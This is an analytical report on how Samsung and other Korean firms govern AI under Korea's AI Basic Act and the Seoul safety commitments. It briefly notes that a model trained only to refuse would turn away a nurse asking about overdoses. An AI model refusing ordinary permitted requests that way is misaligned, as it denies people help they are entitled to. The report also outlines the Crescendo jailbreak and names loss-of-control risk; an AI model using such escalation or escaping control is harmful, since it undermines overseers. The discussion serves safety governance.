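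Samsung has published neither number for Gauss. The closest it comes is in its training-data summary, where it states that its generative AI learned from about one trillion data points. If a data point is a token, and one model was trained on all of them once, that model would need almost 17 trillion parameters to reach the threshold, which is not plausible for a company that mostly makes models for its own devices. If a data point is a document of 1,000 tokens, 17 billion parameters would be enough. But the training data would then total a quadrillion tokens, an extraordinary amount of text, so this reading isn't very plausible either.

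In March 2026 the technology news site ZDNet Korea reported the ministry's statement that the duty covers no Korean company in practice, and that a developer would have to run tens of thousands of graphics processors for several months to reach the threshold. Samsung reportedly owns that many processors, so it may have the hardware, but there is no public evidence that it has used them for a training run of this size.

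Samsung's silence about the size of its models doesn't prove that they are below the threshold, but all the other evidence suggests they are. Samsung could settle the question by stating that no model of its own has used more than, say, 10^25 operations, which would reveal very little to competitors.

### Other companies' models

Google's Gemini, which largely powers Galaxy AI, is more likely to fall under the safety duty. Shin & Kim say the duty applies to "AI service providers", their term for both developers and deployers. Under that wording, Samsung could arguably share the duty if Gemini met all the criteria. It would make more sense for Google to have the duty alone, because only Google knows how much compute it used and can assess the model during training.

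A related problem is whether to count the compute of a single model or of a whole system. At a discussion in the National Assembly in January, a specialist from Startup Alliance said that developers can hardly measure a whole system's compute and that the threshold should apply to single models, ZDNet Korea reported. A Galaxy phone, for example, combines several models from at least two companies, and their total compute would be almost useless for judging how dangerous any one of them is. The question hasn't come up in practice, since the government held in January that no model anywhere met the criteria.

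In March the ministry gave a study group examples of possible amendments, including one that would replace the compute threshold with a measure of actual risk. Small models would then no longer be automatically exempt, and Samsung would need to know whether its models have dangerous capabilities. Its AI Safety Framework has no tests aimed at those capabilities.

### Developer or deployer

Samsung's role under the Act depends on the feature. When Samsung puts its own Gauss model into a phone, it is a developer because it develops the AI and provides it to others. It is probably also a deployer, because it runs a service on the model.

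Samsung is a deployer when it offers its own feature using Google's model. 이 (2026), in *[AI & LAW] 우리 회사 'AI 지도' 그려야*, a column by a lawyer at law firm Hwawoo, describes a typical deployer as a shop that connects an outside language model to its customer chatbot. A photo editing feature that sends pictures to a partner's model seems no different. Samsung might become a developer again if it modified the partner's model, since ZDNet Korea describes developers as companies that build or improve AI.

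The government said in January that the labelling duty falls on the business that ultimately provides the service to the user, according to the broadcaster SBS. Samsung therefore can't leave the labels in its own Gallery app to Google. If a Galaxy owner uses Google's Gemini app, Google is presumably responsible for the labels, even if Samsung installed the app at the factory.

Samsung's internal use of AI mostly falls outside these rules. 이 writes that a company doesn't become a deployer just because its employees summarise documents with AI, and the Act's notice and labelling duties have an exception for purely internal work. The coding assistant built on Gauss and the ChatGPT and Claude accounts therefore fall outside the rules.

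The Korean categories don't match the European ones, although the English names are similar. Cooley notes that a "provider" under the EU's AI Act could be either kind of business in Korea, and so could a "deployer". Samsung sells the same phones in both places, so its lawyers have to classify each feature under both laws.

### An edited photo

When someone uses a Galaxy phone to erase a stranger from a photo and fill in the background, Samsung has to tell the user beforehand that the feature runs on generative AI. Because the user can share the finished photo, Samsung also has to label the file itself under the ministry's guidelines, which Shin & Kim's *The AI Basic Act and the Content Industry* (2026) discusses in detail. Metadata and a notice are enough for an ordinary image but not for a deepfake.

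The Act's deepfake category covers any image that is hard to tell from reality, so it may include her photo, even though most people wouldn't call it a deepfake. ZDNet Korea reports complaints that the category takes in scenery and objects as well as people. An invented stretch of beach may therefore need a visible mark. A cartoon made from a sketch could carry an invisible mark instead, because the government allows those on output such as animation and web comics, according to Kyunghyang Shinmun's *22일 세계 첫 ‘AI 기본법’ 전면 시행…‘미완의 출발’*.

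It is also unclear how much of a photo AI has to change before the duty applies. A representative of start-ups raised this at the January discussion. An official of the National Information Society Agency, a public body that advises on AI law, replied that context matters more than a fixed percentage. That principle is sensible, but it doesn't help Samsung's engineers much, because their software has to decide automatically whether to add a mark.

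Two proposals would make the answer easier. The ministry's March list included limiting the definition of deepfakes to images of people. A bill from July would go further and exempt simple editing, which 안 says includes generating a background as well as correcting colours. The woman's beach would then need no label. But a background can be the important part of a picture, and someone selling a car could also erase a dent from the door by filling in a small area of the photo.

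### What Galaxy phones do

Samsung was marking such images before the Act took effect. Android Authority's *The Galaxy S25 is leading the pack with tracking AI-powered image edits* (2025) describes the text "AI-generated content" at the bottom left of the picture, which Samsung had already used on the Galaxy S24. A support page from the week before the Act took effect still describes a watermark in that corner (Samsung, 2026).

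With the S25, Samsung added a second, machine-readable layer. It joined the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which sets technical standards for recording where digital media come from (Watson, 2025, *Samsung's Galaxy S25 to support AI image provenance*). Under these standards, a phone attaches signed metadata, called content credentials, that records which device and AI tools made the image and who issued the record. The signature makes the credentials harder to forge than ordinary photo metadata.

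Samsung said the credentials could apply to five tools, including Generative Edit, Sketch to Image and Portrait Studio. When someone uses one of them, the phone displays a message that it is adding a watermark and content credentials. PhoneArena's *Your AI-edited photos are about to expose themselves* reports that Samsung has since extended the feature to older phones. Tech Times' *Samsung's Galaxy S26 Will Auto Tag AI‑Generated Photos With New Label* (2026) describes both the watermark and the credentials on the S26.

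On paper, either the visible text or the metadata with the message would be enough to satisfy the guidelines for ordinary images. For deepfakes, compliance depends on the visible text, which people must be able to recognise clearly. Small print in a corner may be hard to read on a busy photo, and under the guidelines, companies should consider their main users' age and physical abilities.

As the Act took effect, Asia Business Daily contrasted Samsung's visible marks with the invisible ones used by Google, OpenAI and Meta. The comparison leaves out Samsung's credentials, but it shows that Samsung chose the mark that ordinary people are more likely to notice.

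Neither layer is hard to remove. A user can crop out the text, and Android Authority calls it trivial to delete the metadata with a common tool. Most apps also couldn't display the credentials in February 2025. PetaPixel's *Samsung’s Image Authenticity Approach is Backward and It’s AI’s Fault* (2025) criticizes Samsung for adding credentials only to AI images. A viewer who finds no credentials therefore can't tell an untouched photo from an AI image whose credentials have been removed. Adding credentials to ordinary photos as well would help, but the Act requires marks only on what AI produces.

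### A switch for the watermark

Samsung may soon let users turn off the visible mark on photos edited with Galaxy AI. *Samsung could let you turn off the AI watermark* (Gangwar and AssembleDebug, 2026) reports that text in a test version of One UI 9.5 suggests such an option. The phone might also warn users that they are responsible for obeying laws on labelling AI content. The credentials would probably stay. This evidence comes from unfinished code that Samsung may never release.

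In Korea, the switch would be acceptable for ordinary images as long as the metadata and the notice remained. For realistic ones, it would probably break the rule on deepfakes. The warning wouldn't help Samsung, because the labelling duty is Samsung's, not the user's. Samsung could avoid the problem by leaving the switch out of phones sold in Korea, or by offering it only for tools that make cartoons and stickers. Even if it did neither, a fine would be unlikely before the ministry's grace period ends.

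### Text and voice

The rules for text are looser. Under the guidelines, a service that helps draft documents needs only a logo and a notice beforehand, not a label on each piece of writing. When a user exports the text as a file, the company can put the label in the document's header or metadata.

In September 2026 Samsung added a label for text made with Galaxy AI to its note-taking app. Mishra (2026), in *Samsung Notes now labels text created with Galaxy AI*, reports that the label doesn't cover the writing itself. The label fits the guidelines for text inside an app. Text copied into a message is harder to label because its metadata isn't copied with it, and Shin & Kim's account gives no method for labeling it. The stricter deepfake rule doesn't apply to text, because it covers sound, images and video.

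The guidelines also mention household appliances that respond to speech. A voice assistant should announce itself by sound or on a screen before use, and a physical product should be labeled on the outside as running on AI. A Samsung refrigerator with a generative voice assistant may therefore need a sticker as well as a software notice. Samsung doesn't have to repeat the notice each time someone speaks to the refrigerator.

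### Health features

Health care and medical devices are both on the Act's list of high-impact areas. In CSET's translation, "medical devices" means devices as defined in Korea's medical device laws, including digital ones. The first question is therefore how Korean law classifies a feature. A step counter probably isn't a medical device, while an app that looks for signs of heart disease may well be.

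A hypothetical watch app that warns its wearer of an irregular heartbeat would appear to be high-impact AI under the wording of Article 2 if the authorities had approved it as a medical device. It would fall in a listed area, and it could seriously affect someone's health, because a wearer who gets no warning may put off seeing a doctor.

But according to ZDNet Korea, the ministry said in January that only fully automatic systems count as high-impact AI. The watch app would presumably not count, because a person decides what to do about the warning.

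That argument is weaker when the app gives no warning. If the app misses an irregular heartbeat, no human will know there is anything to review. The January reading is therefore weak protection for a feature like this.

Unlocking a phone with a face or fingerprint is outside the list, which includes biometric data only when it is used for criminal investigations and arrests.

### Hiring

The Act's list of high-impact uses also includes recruitment. A ministry official told Kyunghyang Shinmun that an AI hiring recommendation isn't high-impact if the personnel department makes the decision. By that reading, if Samsung used AI to rank applicants, whether the system counted as high-impact would again depend on who made the final choice.

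According to Kim, the lawyer Kang Ji-won argues that human review doesn't settle the question by itself, because it also matters how much the AI's score influenced the result. A recruiter who receives 5,000 applications and reads only the 50 with the highest scores makes the final decision about just those 50, since the scores have already ruled out the other 4,950.

Kang also describes a gap that would affect Samsung as an employer. A bank that screens loans with its own AI could claim that it is neither a developer nor a deployer, because it provides customers with loans, not AI. Samsung could make the same argument about jobs if it screened applicants with its own AI. If the argument held, Samsung might not even have to tell applicants that software had assessed them, and they could hardly challenge an assessment they didn't know about. Kang argues that the law should rule this reading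 out, but doesn't claim that such companies are exempt.

One proposal on the ministry's March list would add a category modelled on the EU's "deployer", which could cover companies that use AI without selling it, but another would narrow high-impact AI to systems *intended* for a listed area. Under that second change, if a recruiter summarised CVs with the general writing tools on a Galaxy phone, Samsung would have a good argument that it never intended the tools for hiring.

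As the ministry currently reads the Act, Samsung's main duty in this group is to check whether a product is high-impact before offering it, even when the answer is obvious. Samsung can ask the ministry for a formal answer, but start-ups complain that the ministry wants an outline of the training data, which may contain trade secrets. For a feature that runs on Gemini, Samsung would need some of that information from Google.

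### The Commitments and the Act compared

The table compares the main promises in AGORA's copy of the Commitments with the Act. The last column assumes that no Samsung model meets the criteria for the safety duty and that the ministry keeps its narrow reading of high-impact AI.

| Promised in Seoul | In the Act | For Samsung today |
|---|---|---|
| Let users know whether sound or images come from AI | Required of companies that offer generative AI, and extended to text | Law |
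| Assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life (I and III) | Required for high-performance AI | Voluntary |
| Set thresholds for intolerable risk (II) | No equivalent | Voluntary |
| Halt a model if safeguards can't keep the risk below the threshold (IV) | No equivalent, though the ministry can suspend a service that threatens safety | Voluntary |
| Assign roles and resources (VI) | A risk management system for high-performance AI, and named supervisors for high-impact AI | Voluntary |
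| Publish a framework and report on it (preamble and VII) | Reports to the ministry for high-performance AI, and a public summary for high-impact AI | Voluntary |
| Explain the part outsiders play (VIII) | No equivalent | Voluntary |

Labelling AI-generated content is the one Seoul promise that has become law for Samsung. It comes from the list of best practices that precedes the eight commitments, and it was one of the easiest to keep because Samsung was already marking images when it signed. The legal duty also covers the small models in phones, while the Seoul promise covered only frontier models.

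The Act includes some duties that the Commitments don't. Samsung has to tell people in advance that a product uses generative AI and check its products against the high-impact list. It also has to answer to a ministry that can investigate and order corrections.

The power to suspend a service is a poor substitute for the promise in Commitment IV to halt a model, because people may already be using the service when the ministry acts. By then, an on-device model would be on phones that people have bought.

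A future Gauss model could match the best models and still fall below the Act's fixed compute threshold. It would be a frontier model under the Commitments, but only Samsung's Seoul pledge would commit the company to assessing the model's severe risks.

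## How other large Korean groups govern AI

Samsung, SK and LG are chaebol, Korean conglomerates in which a founding family controls many legally separate companies. Naver and Kakao are internet companies that grew from start-ups, and KT, the former state telephone company, has no controlling family. Because chaebol companies are legally separate, an AI rule that LG's research institute adopts doesn't automatically bind the LG company that makes televisions, whereas a rule that Naver's board adopts can cover most of what Naver sells.

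This section compares Samsung with LG AI Research, SK Telecom, KT, Naver and Kakao on who makes decisions about AI, what they assess before release, what they publish, and what they changed because of the AI Basic Act. Naver is the fairest comparison because it is the only one of the five that signed the Commitments.

### Naver's framework of 2024

Naver published its *AI Safety Framework (ASF)* on 17 June 2024, less than four weeks after signing and almost eight months before the deadline. The framework is only nine pages long, including the cover, but it focuses on severe risks from the start.

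Naver's framework covers two categories of risk, neither of which Samsung's framework mentions. The first is loss of control, which means AI systems causing "severe disempowerment of the human species". The second is misuse, which means people using AI contrary to its intended purpose. Naver gives the example of developing biochemical weapons.

Naver sorts AI into three levels when assessing the risk of loss of control. "Frontier AI" has the best capabilities available now or in the near future. Naver aims to evaluate it every three months, or sooner if performance has increased sixfold, and suggests training compute as a rough measure of performance. "Hyperscale AI", the level below, has no evaluation cycle. "Future AI" doesn't exist yet, so Naver will decide on a cycle later.

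The three-month limit will usually apply before the sixfold rule, because performance that grew sixfold every quarter would grow 1,296-fold in a year. The sixfold rule is more useful for a sudden jump, such as when a company finishes a model just a month after the previous evaluation, using ten times the compute of its last one.

It's less clear whether the cycle ever applied to Naver's own model. In the same document, Naver describes itself as the third company in the world to build a "hyperscale" language model centred on its own country's language. If the word means the same thing in both places, HyperCLOVA X, Naver's main model, belongs to the level that has no evaluation cycle. Naver also doesn't specify what the quarterly evaluators test, or which results should concern them.

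Naver's rules on misuse are more concrete. The company decides how to handle a system based on whether its purpose is general or special and how much it needs safety guardrails.

| | Low need for guardrails | High need for guardrails |
|---|---|---|
| General purpose | Deploy, then monitor | Withhold until further safety measures are in place |
| Special purpose | Open only to authorised users | Do not deploy |

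If testers found that a general chatbot gave useful advice on making a nerve agent, the chatbot would belong in the top right cell. Naver would hold it back, add safeguards, and release it once the safeguards had proved effective. Naver might release a model built for chemists only to approved laboratories. If that model also needed strong guardrails, Naver wouldn't deploy it at all.

This is close to Commitment IV, and METR counts Naver's policy among the nine policies with conditions for halting deployment. But METR finds no capability thresholds in it. Naver's table doesn't define a "high" need for guardrails, so two careful testers could put the same chatbot in different cells. METR also finds no conditions for halting development. The policy has five of METR's nine common elements.

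The tests Naver describes cover more ordinary harms than its risk categories do. It uses three Korean datasets, mostly about bias and sensitive questions. In April 2024 it held a red-teaming contest that covered seven areas, including discrimination, disinformation, illegal content and cyberattacks, but not weapons.

Naver is much clearer than Samsung about who makes decisions on AI risks. Its Future AI Center brought teams together to discuss risks, a working group chose which issues to raise, and the board or its risk management committee made the final decision. Asia Business Daily's *Naver Establishes AI Safety Research Organization Directly Under CEO Choi Su-yeon* also describes the Center as a research body that works on safety technology and AI ethics policy.

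### What Naver changed in 2026

Naver's second edition, dated 7 July 2026, relabels the first "Beta" and moves the focus from models to services. Naver presented it at a forum in Seoul the next day. *Naver Overhauls AI Safety Framework… Expands Scrutiny to Include Users and Services* (Lee, 2026) quotes Song Dae-seop, the company's AI safety policy leader, as saying that the challenge now includes services that combine several models and reach tens of millions of people.

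Naver's new risk list has nine categories, which pair each of three groups (users, other members of society, and the "AI service ecosystem") with each of three harms (threats to life and physical safety, economic harm, and unjust discrimination). Naver no longer mentions weapons, though help with a weapon would presumably count as a threat to the lives of members of society. Loss of control is also no longer a category.

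Naver's new table sets the safety measures for each service. The "special" category, which once covered uses such as biochemical weapons, now covers areas where high-impact AI, as the Act defines it, is in use. A service in a special area needs an impact assessment before launch and further evaluations afterwards if its impact is high, or suitable safeguards in advance if its impact is low. Services elsewhere with a high expected impact also need suitable safeguards in advance. For a narrow service with a low impact, Naver sets basic measures and handles problems after launch.

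The strictest level may cover no services if Naver follows the government's narrow reading of high-impact AI. If Naver uses the Act's wording instead, a health service might need the full assessment.

The new table leaves out the three-month cycle and any instruction not to deploy, which were the two clearest advantages that Naver's framework had over Samsung's. Naver says it uses evaluation results to determine "whether the service meets our safety standards", which implies that a service could fail, but it doesn't publish the standards or say what happens after a failure.

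Naver's 2024 framework may still apply. The copy on its website lists the AI Safety Center as the document's manager, but Naver set up that centre only in March 2026, so someone has edited the document since. Naver may intend to keep both texts, one for models and one for services, but it doesn't say so in the new edition. The Commitments allow a company to change its approach if it explains why. Naver gives sensible reasons for adding services but none for leaving out loss of control.

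Other changes are improvements. Naver now considers how models behave in combination, including models from other companies, which Samsung's framework does not cover. Naver also says it consults independent outside experts on safety evaluations and important decisions, which partly meets Commitment VIII.

The new centre, under the chief responsibility officer, is responsible for checking safety across the company. Teams that run a service apply the framework, the centre guides and supports them but stays independent, and the board's risk management committee makes the final decision. A consultation process called CHEC 2.0 covers each service from planning to evaluation after launch. Lee reports that Naver used it from design to launch for AI Tab, a service unveiled in June. Naver doesn't say in the framework whether the process has ever delayed a product.

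### LG's count of its own problems

LG AI Research, LG's research institute, builds the EXAONE models. It didn't sign the Commitments, but it publishes more figures about its safety work than Samsung does. Most of these figures come from its *LG Accountability Report on AI Ethics 2025* (2026), which covers one calendar year.

At LG, a committee of internal executives makes the final decisions on ethical issues. Below it, the AI Ethics Office runs policy, and a task force set up in 2025 brings together specialists in ethics, model research and services. Ethics officers from the main LG companies meet quarterly to compare problems and regulations. This helps coordinate the chaebol's separate companies, but LG describes the meetings as consultation, so each company presumably still makes its own decisions.

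The institute's main procedure is an ethics impact assessment, which Asia Business Daily's *LG Presents AI Technology Enhancing Data Reliability at 'Paris AI Summit'* describes as mandatory for all its research projects. It has five stages. A team describes its project, identifies what could go wrong, and proposes remedies. It then ranks the remedies in four levels of priority and gives each one a person in charge and a deadline. At the end of the project, someone checks whether the team has carried out the remedies.

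In 2025 LG assessed about 60 projects and found 219 potential risks, compared with 229 in 70 projects the year before. Teams dealt with 180 of the 219 (82.19%), up from 80.97%. The other 39 mostly belonged to projects that LG had postponed or continued into another phase. The IEEE Standards Association's *LG AI Research's 2025 Ethical Priorities* says LG closed about 82% of the risks. LG's own claim is slightly weaker, because LG counts remedies that teams have put in place, whether or not they work.

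Most of these risks are not severe. Data problems made up 60%, such as datasets that don't represent the people a system will serve, or uncertain copyright. Another 14% involved unclear responsibilities, up from 8%, because LG had more projects with outside partners. An assessment like this could easily miss a model that can provide dangerous information about pathogens. But it does include a failure rate, which Samsung has never published for its AI checks.

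### How LG tests EXAONE

LG uses a list of 226 risks for its AI models, divided into four groups: 55 concern universal human values, 75 concern social safety, 60 concern Korean sensitivities such as disputed history, and 36 are future risks such as "loss of AI control". Each risk has five criteria, and an answer that violates any of them counts as inappropriate.

This is a fairly precise standard for a single answer, but it doesn't work as a risk threshold because LG doesn't say how many inappropriate answers would keep a model from release.

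Internal and outside red teams attacked LG's EXAONE models in six languages. One of their methods, Crescendo, starts with harmless questions and moves gradually towards a forbidden one. LG then used the successful attacks to train the models to refuse or answer safely, and added newly discovered risks to its list.

LG also built a 2,260-item test from the list, with at least ten items for each risk. K-EXAONE, its 236-billion-parameter model of January 2026, scored 96.1. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored 92.5, DeepSeek-V3.2 73.0 and a large Qwen3 model 66.2. If the score is the percentage of acceptable answers, K-EXAONE failed about 88 items.

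The same LG institute wrote the list of risks, trained K-EXAONE on attacks based on that list, and wrote the test, so the result is not the "independent validation" LG presents it as. The other developers had never seen the list. K-EXAONE may well be safer than DeepSeek's model for Korean users, but LG's test would tend to favour it even if it weren't.

The test also measures only a model's answers, not its capabilities. A model could give acceptable answers to every question about losing control of AI and still be capable of breaking into a server. Anyone can also download EXAONE's weights and retrain the model, after which the score no longer applies. Downloads of the series had passed 8.8 million by December 2025.

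LG names its test, gives the score and compares it with the scores of named models, while Samsung doesn't identify its reference models. LG also published red-team results for an earlier model, EXAONE 3.5, in LG AI Research's *[AI Accountability Report on AI Ethics EP.1] Inclusive AI*.

LG is also unusually open about training data. It built an AI agent, EXAONE Nexus, that traces a dataset back through its sources to find licence problems. Of 2,852 public datasets whose stated licences seemed to allow commercial use, the agent found that only 605 could be used to train a commercial model. LG reports that the agent traced sources with 81% accuracy, compared with 64% for human lawyers, who still make the final judgment. At that accuracy, 605 is only an estimate, but it suggests that a company that copies a dataset's stated licence onto a data card will often record the wrong terms.

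LG Electronics, which makes televisions and appliances, is the LG company most similar to Samsung Electronics. It involves research, quality, legal and security staff in its AI governance. Its home hub, ThinQ On, was the first AI product to receive an AI ethics certificate from IEEE, an international engineering association. The authorised assessor was LG AI Research, a sister company. Its assessment may have been honest, but it was less independent than Samsung's appliance certificates, which came from outside the group.

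### SK Telecom's rules and its large model

SK Telecom, the SK group's mobile operator, calls its 2024 AI principles T.H.E. AI, short for "by Telco, for Humanity, with Ethics AI". In October of that year, the company turned them into a code of conduct and added the code to its internal regulations, according to Asia Business Daily's *SKT Presents 'Responsible AI' Code of Conduct*. All employees pledged to follow the code.

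The programme was still active in 2026. SK Telecom opened an AI Governance Portal in September 2025 to manage the reliability and safety of its AI services. A month later, it presented the principles and the portal to officials of the UN human rights office, according to Asia Business Daily's *Introduction and Discussion of SK Telecom’s Proprietary AI Governance Principles*.

SK Telecom's *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how the company added safety to the later stages of its latest model's reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers and receives scores for them. Another language model judged answers to red-team prompts on nine dimensions, such as insults, hate, bias and illegal activity, and on whether they were informative. A safe and useful reply therefore scored higher than a simple refusal. This matters because a model that learns only to refuse will also turn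 away a nurse asking about an overdose.

The listed harms are mostly the everyday kind that Samsung tests for, though "illegal activity" could include weapons. Unlike with Samsung's tests, outsiders can read how the scoring works.

SK Telecom also says it replaces email addresses and phone numbers with placeholders in text that it collected itself. It uses public datasets as they are because, it says, their publishers have their own procedures for personal information. LG's results were about licences, not privacy, but they are a reason to be careful about relying on publishers.

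The report also gives the two numbers that Samsung withholds for Gauss. A.X K2 has 688 billion parameters, of which it uses 33 billion for each token, and it learned from about 8.5 trillion tokens. The usual formula gives its approximate training compute:

6 × (33 × 10^9) × (8.5 × 10^12) ≈ 1.7 × 10^24 operations

That is about one fifty-ninth of the Act's threshold for high-performance AI. SK Telecom planned to train for about 70 days on 512 Nvidia B200 chips, which is consistent with the ministry's statement that reaching the threshold would take tens of thousands of processors. One of the largest models in Korea is therefore far below the threshold for the safety duty, though SK Telecom still tested it and trained it for safety.

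Outsiders have also had a chance to attack its predecessor, A.X K1. SK Telecom's *SKT, 세계 무대서 국가대표 AI 모델 신뢰성 검증한다* (2026) announced that about 100 evaluators would look for discriminatory answers, privacy violations and other misuse in the model at a trade fair in Barcelona on 3 March. GSMA, the mobile operators' association, and the Korean testing company Selectstar organised the event. SK Telecom said it would use the results to improve the model. A one-day event can't replace a long expert evaluation, but Samsung's framework doesn't mention outside testers at all.

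Public money is one reason for this activity. A.X K2 is part of a government project to build Korean foundation models. Financial News lists five groups that entered (SK Telecom, LG AI Research, Naver Cloud, NC AI and Upstage) and reports that the ministry planned to reduce them to two by 2027. Competing publicly for government support gives these companies a reason to describe their models. Samsung doesn't have that reason because it leads none of the five groups.

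### KT and Kakao

KT says it founded its Responsible AI Center in April 2024, a month before it joined the Pledge. It also appointed a chief responsible AI officer, the first at a Korean telecom company. The Center researches responsible AI and develops KT's principles and its system for sorting AI by level of risk.

In an interview in GSMA's *Advancing Responsible AI*, Soonmin Bae of KT said the company had shifted from reacting to problems to preventing them. GSMA agreed that KT had moved from "Performing" to "Advanced" in key areas of the association's roadmap. GSMA represents KT's industry, so its assessment is weaker evidence than an audit. The maturity level also doesn't show whether the officer can stop a launch.

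KT publishes a Responsible AI Report every year. According to Digital Today, one edition explains how KT evaluates the social impact and safety of its own models and describes SafetyGuard, a guardrail for them.

The Center continued its research in 2026. Edaily reported that in June KT released a Korean safety benchmark for models that read images as well as text, soon after releasing another that covers several languages. *KSAFE-MM* (2026), the paper on the Korean benchmark, classifies risks by how they cause harm rather than by topic. It argues that this stops categories from overlapping and makes gaps easier to find. Its list of risks includes "weaponization" and "anthropomorphism", the danger of treating an AI as a person. Some test cases adapt an existing benchmark, and others draw on Korean culture.

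KT expects companies to use the benchmark to check services before launch and to test guardrails. The dataset is public, so Samsung, whose phones let people edit photos and ask questions about them, could already run it.

Kakao, which owns Korea's main messaging app, runs a programme called the AI Safety Initiative. According to Edaily, KT Cloud announced in June 2026 that it would work with Kakao to offer customers AI infrastructure combined with safety technology. This shows that Kakao is working on AI safety, but not who at Kakao approves a model or what it tests beforehand, so the comparison below leaves Kakao out.

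### Preparing for the Act

Startup Alliance's survey of start-ups provides little evidence of how ready these large companies are, because they have legal departments and had already set up ethics offices. The evidence about them comes mostly from their own announcements.

Digital Today reported that telecom operators revised their terms of service and interfaces, then made organisational changes. SK Telecom began a staff campaign called "Good AI" on 22 January, the day the Act took effect. Digital Today's *SKT launches Good AI internal campaign to share AI Framework Act details* says employees received a simple summary of the Act and of privacy rules, and the company upgraded the procedures in its governance portal. The portal upgrade is probably more important than the summary, because a company can't label its generative AI services or check them against the high-impact list until it knows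 which services it has.

LG AI Research said it would base its impact assessment on levels of risk from 2026, citing both the Korean Act and the EU AI Act. Until then, every project had gone through the same five stages. Under the new system, LG could spend more time assessing a medical model and less on one that sorts documents. But the initial risk rating could become the most important decision, and teams would have a reason to rate their own projects as low risk.

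Naver tied its strictest checks to high-impact AI. It also promised easily recognisable notices on generated content that could pass for real and might mislead or harm users. This promise closely resembles the Act's rule on deepfakes but is slightly narrower, because the Act requires a label even without a risk of harm.

None of this proves that the companies comply. An employee can read a summary and still release a song or picture without the right label. During the ministry's current grace period, there are no fines or corrective orders that would show who has made mistakes.

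Companies' work on notices, labels and the high-impact check shows that they take these parts of the Act seriously. All three could apply to their services. The safety duty, which is closest to the Commitments, seems to have changed what they do very little. Naver removed its rules on frontier models from its main framework six months after the Act came into force.

### The companies compared

| Company | Who decides | What it assesses before release | What it publishes | What changed with the Act |
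|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung Electronics | An internal council and a committee under the CEO, with no stated power to block a release | On-device models, with unnamed benchmarks and a red team | A five-page framework and general descriptions, but no results | Little that is visible, and its image labels are older than the Act |
| Naver | The board's risk management committee | Services, by area, reach and impact | Two frameworks and a progress report | Strictest checks tied to high-impact AI |
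| LG AI Research | A committee of executives | All research projects, and models against 226 risks | Yearly figures, including unfinished remedies, and safety scores | A risk-based assessment from 2026 |
| SK Telecom | A code of conduct and a portal guide decisions | Safety training with red-team prompts, and an outside red-team event | Model size, training data and methods | Staff campaign and upgraded portal |
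| KT | A chief responsible AI officer leads the work | Social impact and safety of its own models | A yearly report and public benchmarks | Part of the telecom companies' wider changes to terms and governance |

Some of these differences arise because LG AI Research and SK Telecom build large models, release the weights and want other developers to use them. Those developers expect to know a model's size, how it was trained and how it compares with rivals. Samsung makes Gauss mainly for its own products and staff, so it has no such audience. A general model that answers anyone in several languages also needs broader red teaming than one that shortens messages on a phone. It would be unfair to expect Samsung to produce a long technical report for every small model.

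Size doesn't explain most of the gap in disclosure, though. LG's most useful figure, the number of remedies its teams didn't finish, comes from ordinary projects with ordinary data problems. Samsung already has checklists and re-assessments, so it could count unfinished remedies too. It could also name its benchmarks, as LG does. Naver explains in only a few lines that its board has the final say.

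Samsung is more open than Naver about how it tests its AI. It describes the process phase by phase, while Naver says little about how an evaluation works. Anyone setting up a testing team would learn more from Samsung's document.

But Naver's 2024 framework is the better guide to severe risks. In it, Naver defined loss of control and set a schedule for it, even though the company said this risk went far beyond the implications of automation at the time.
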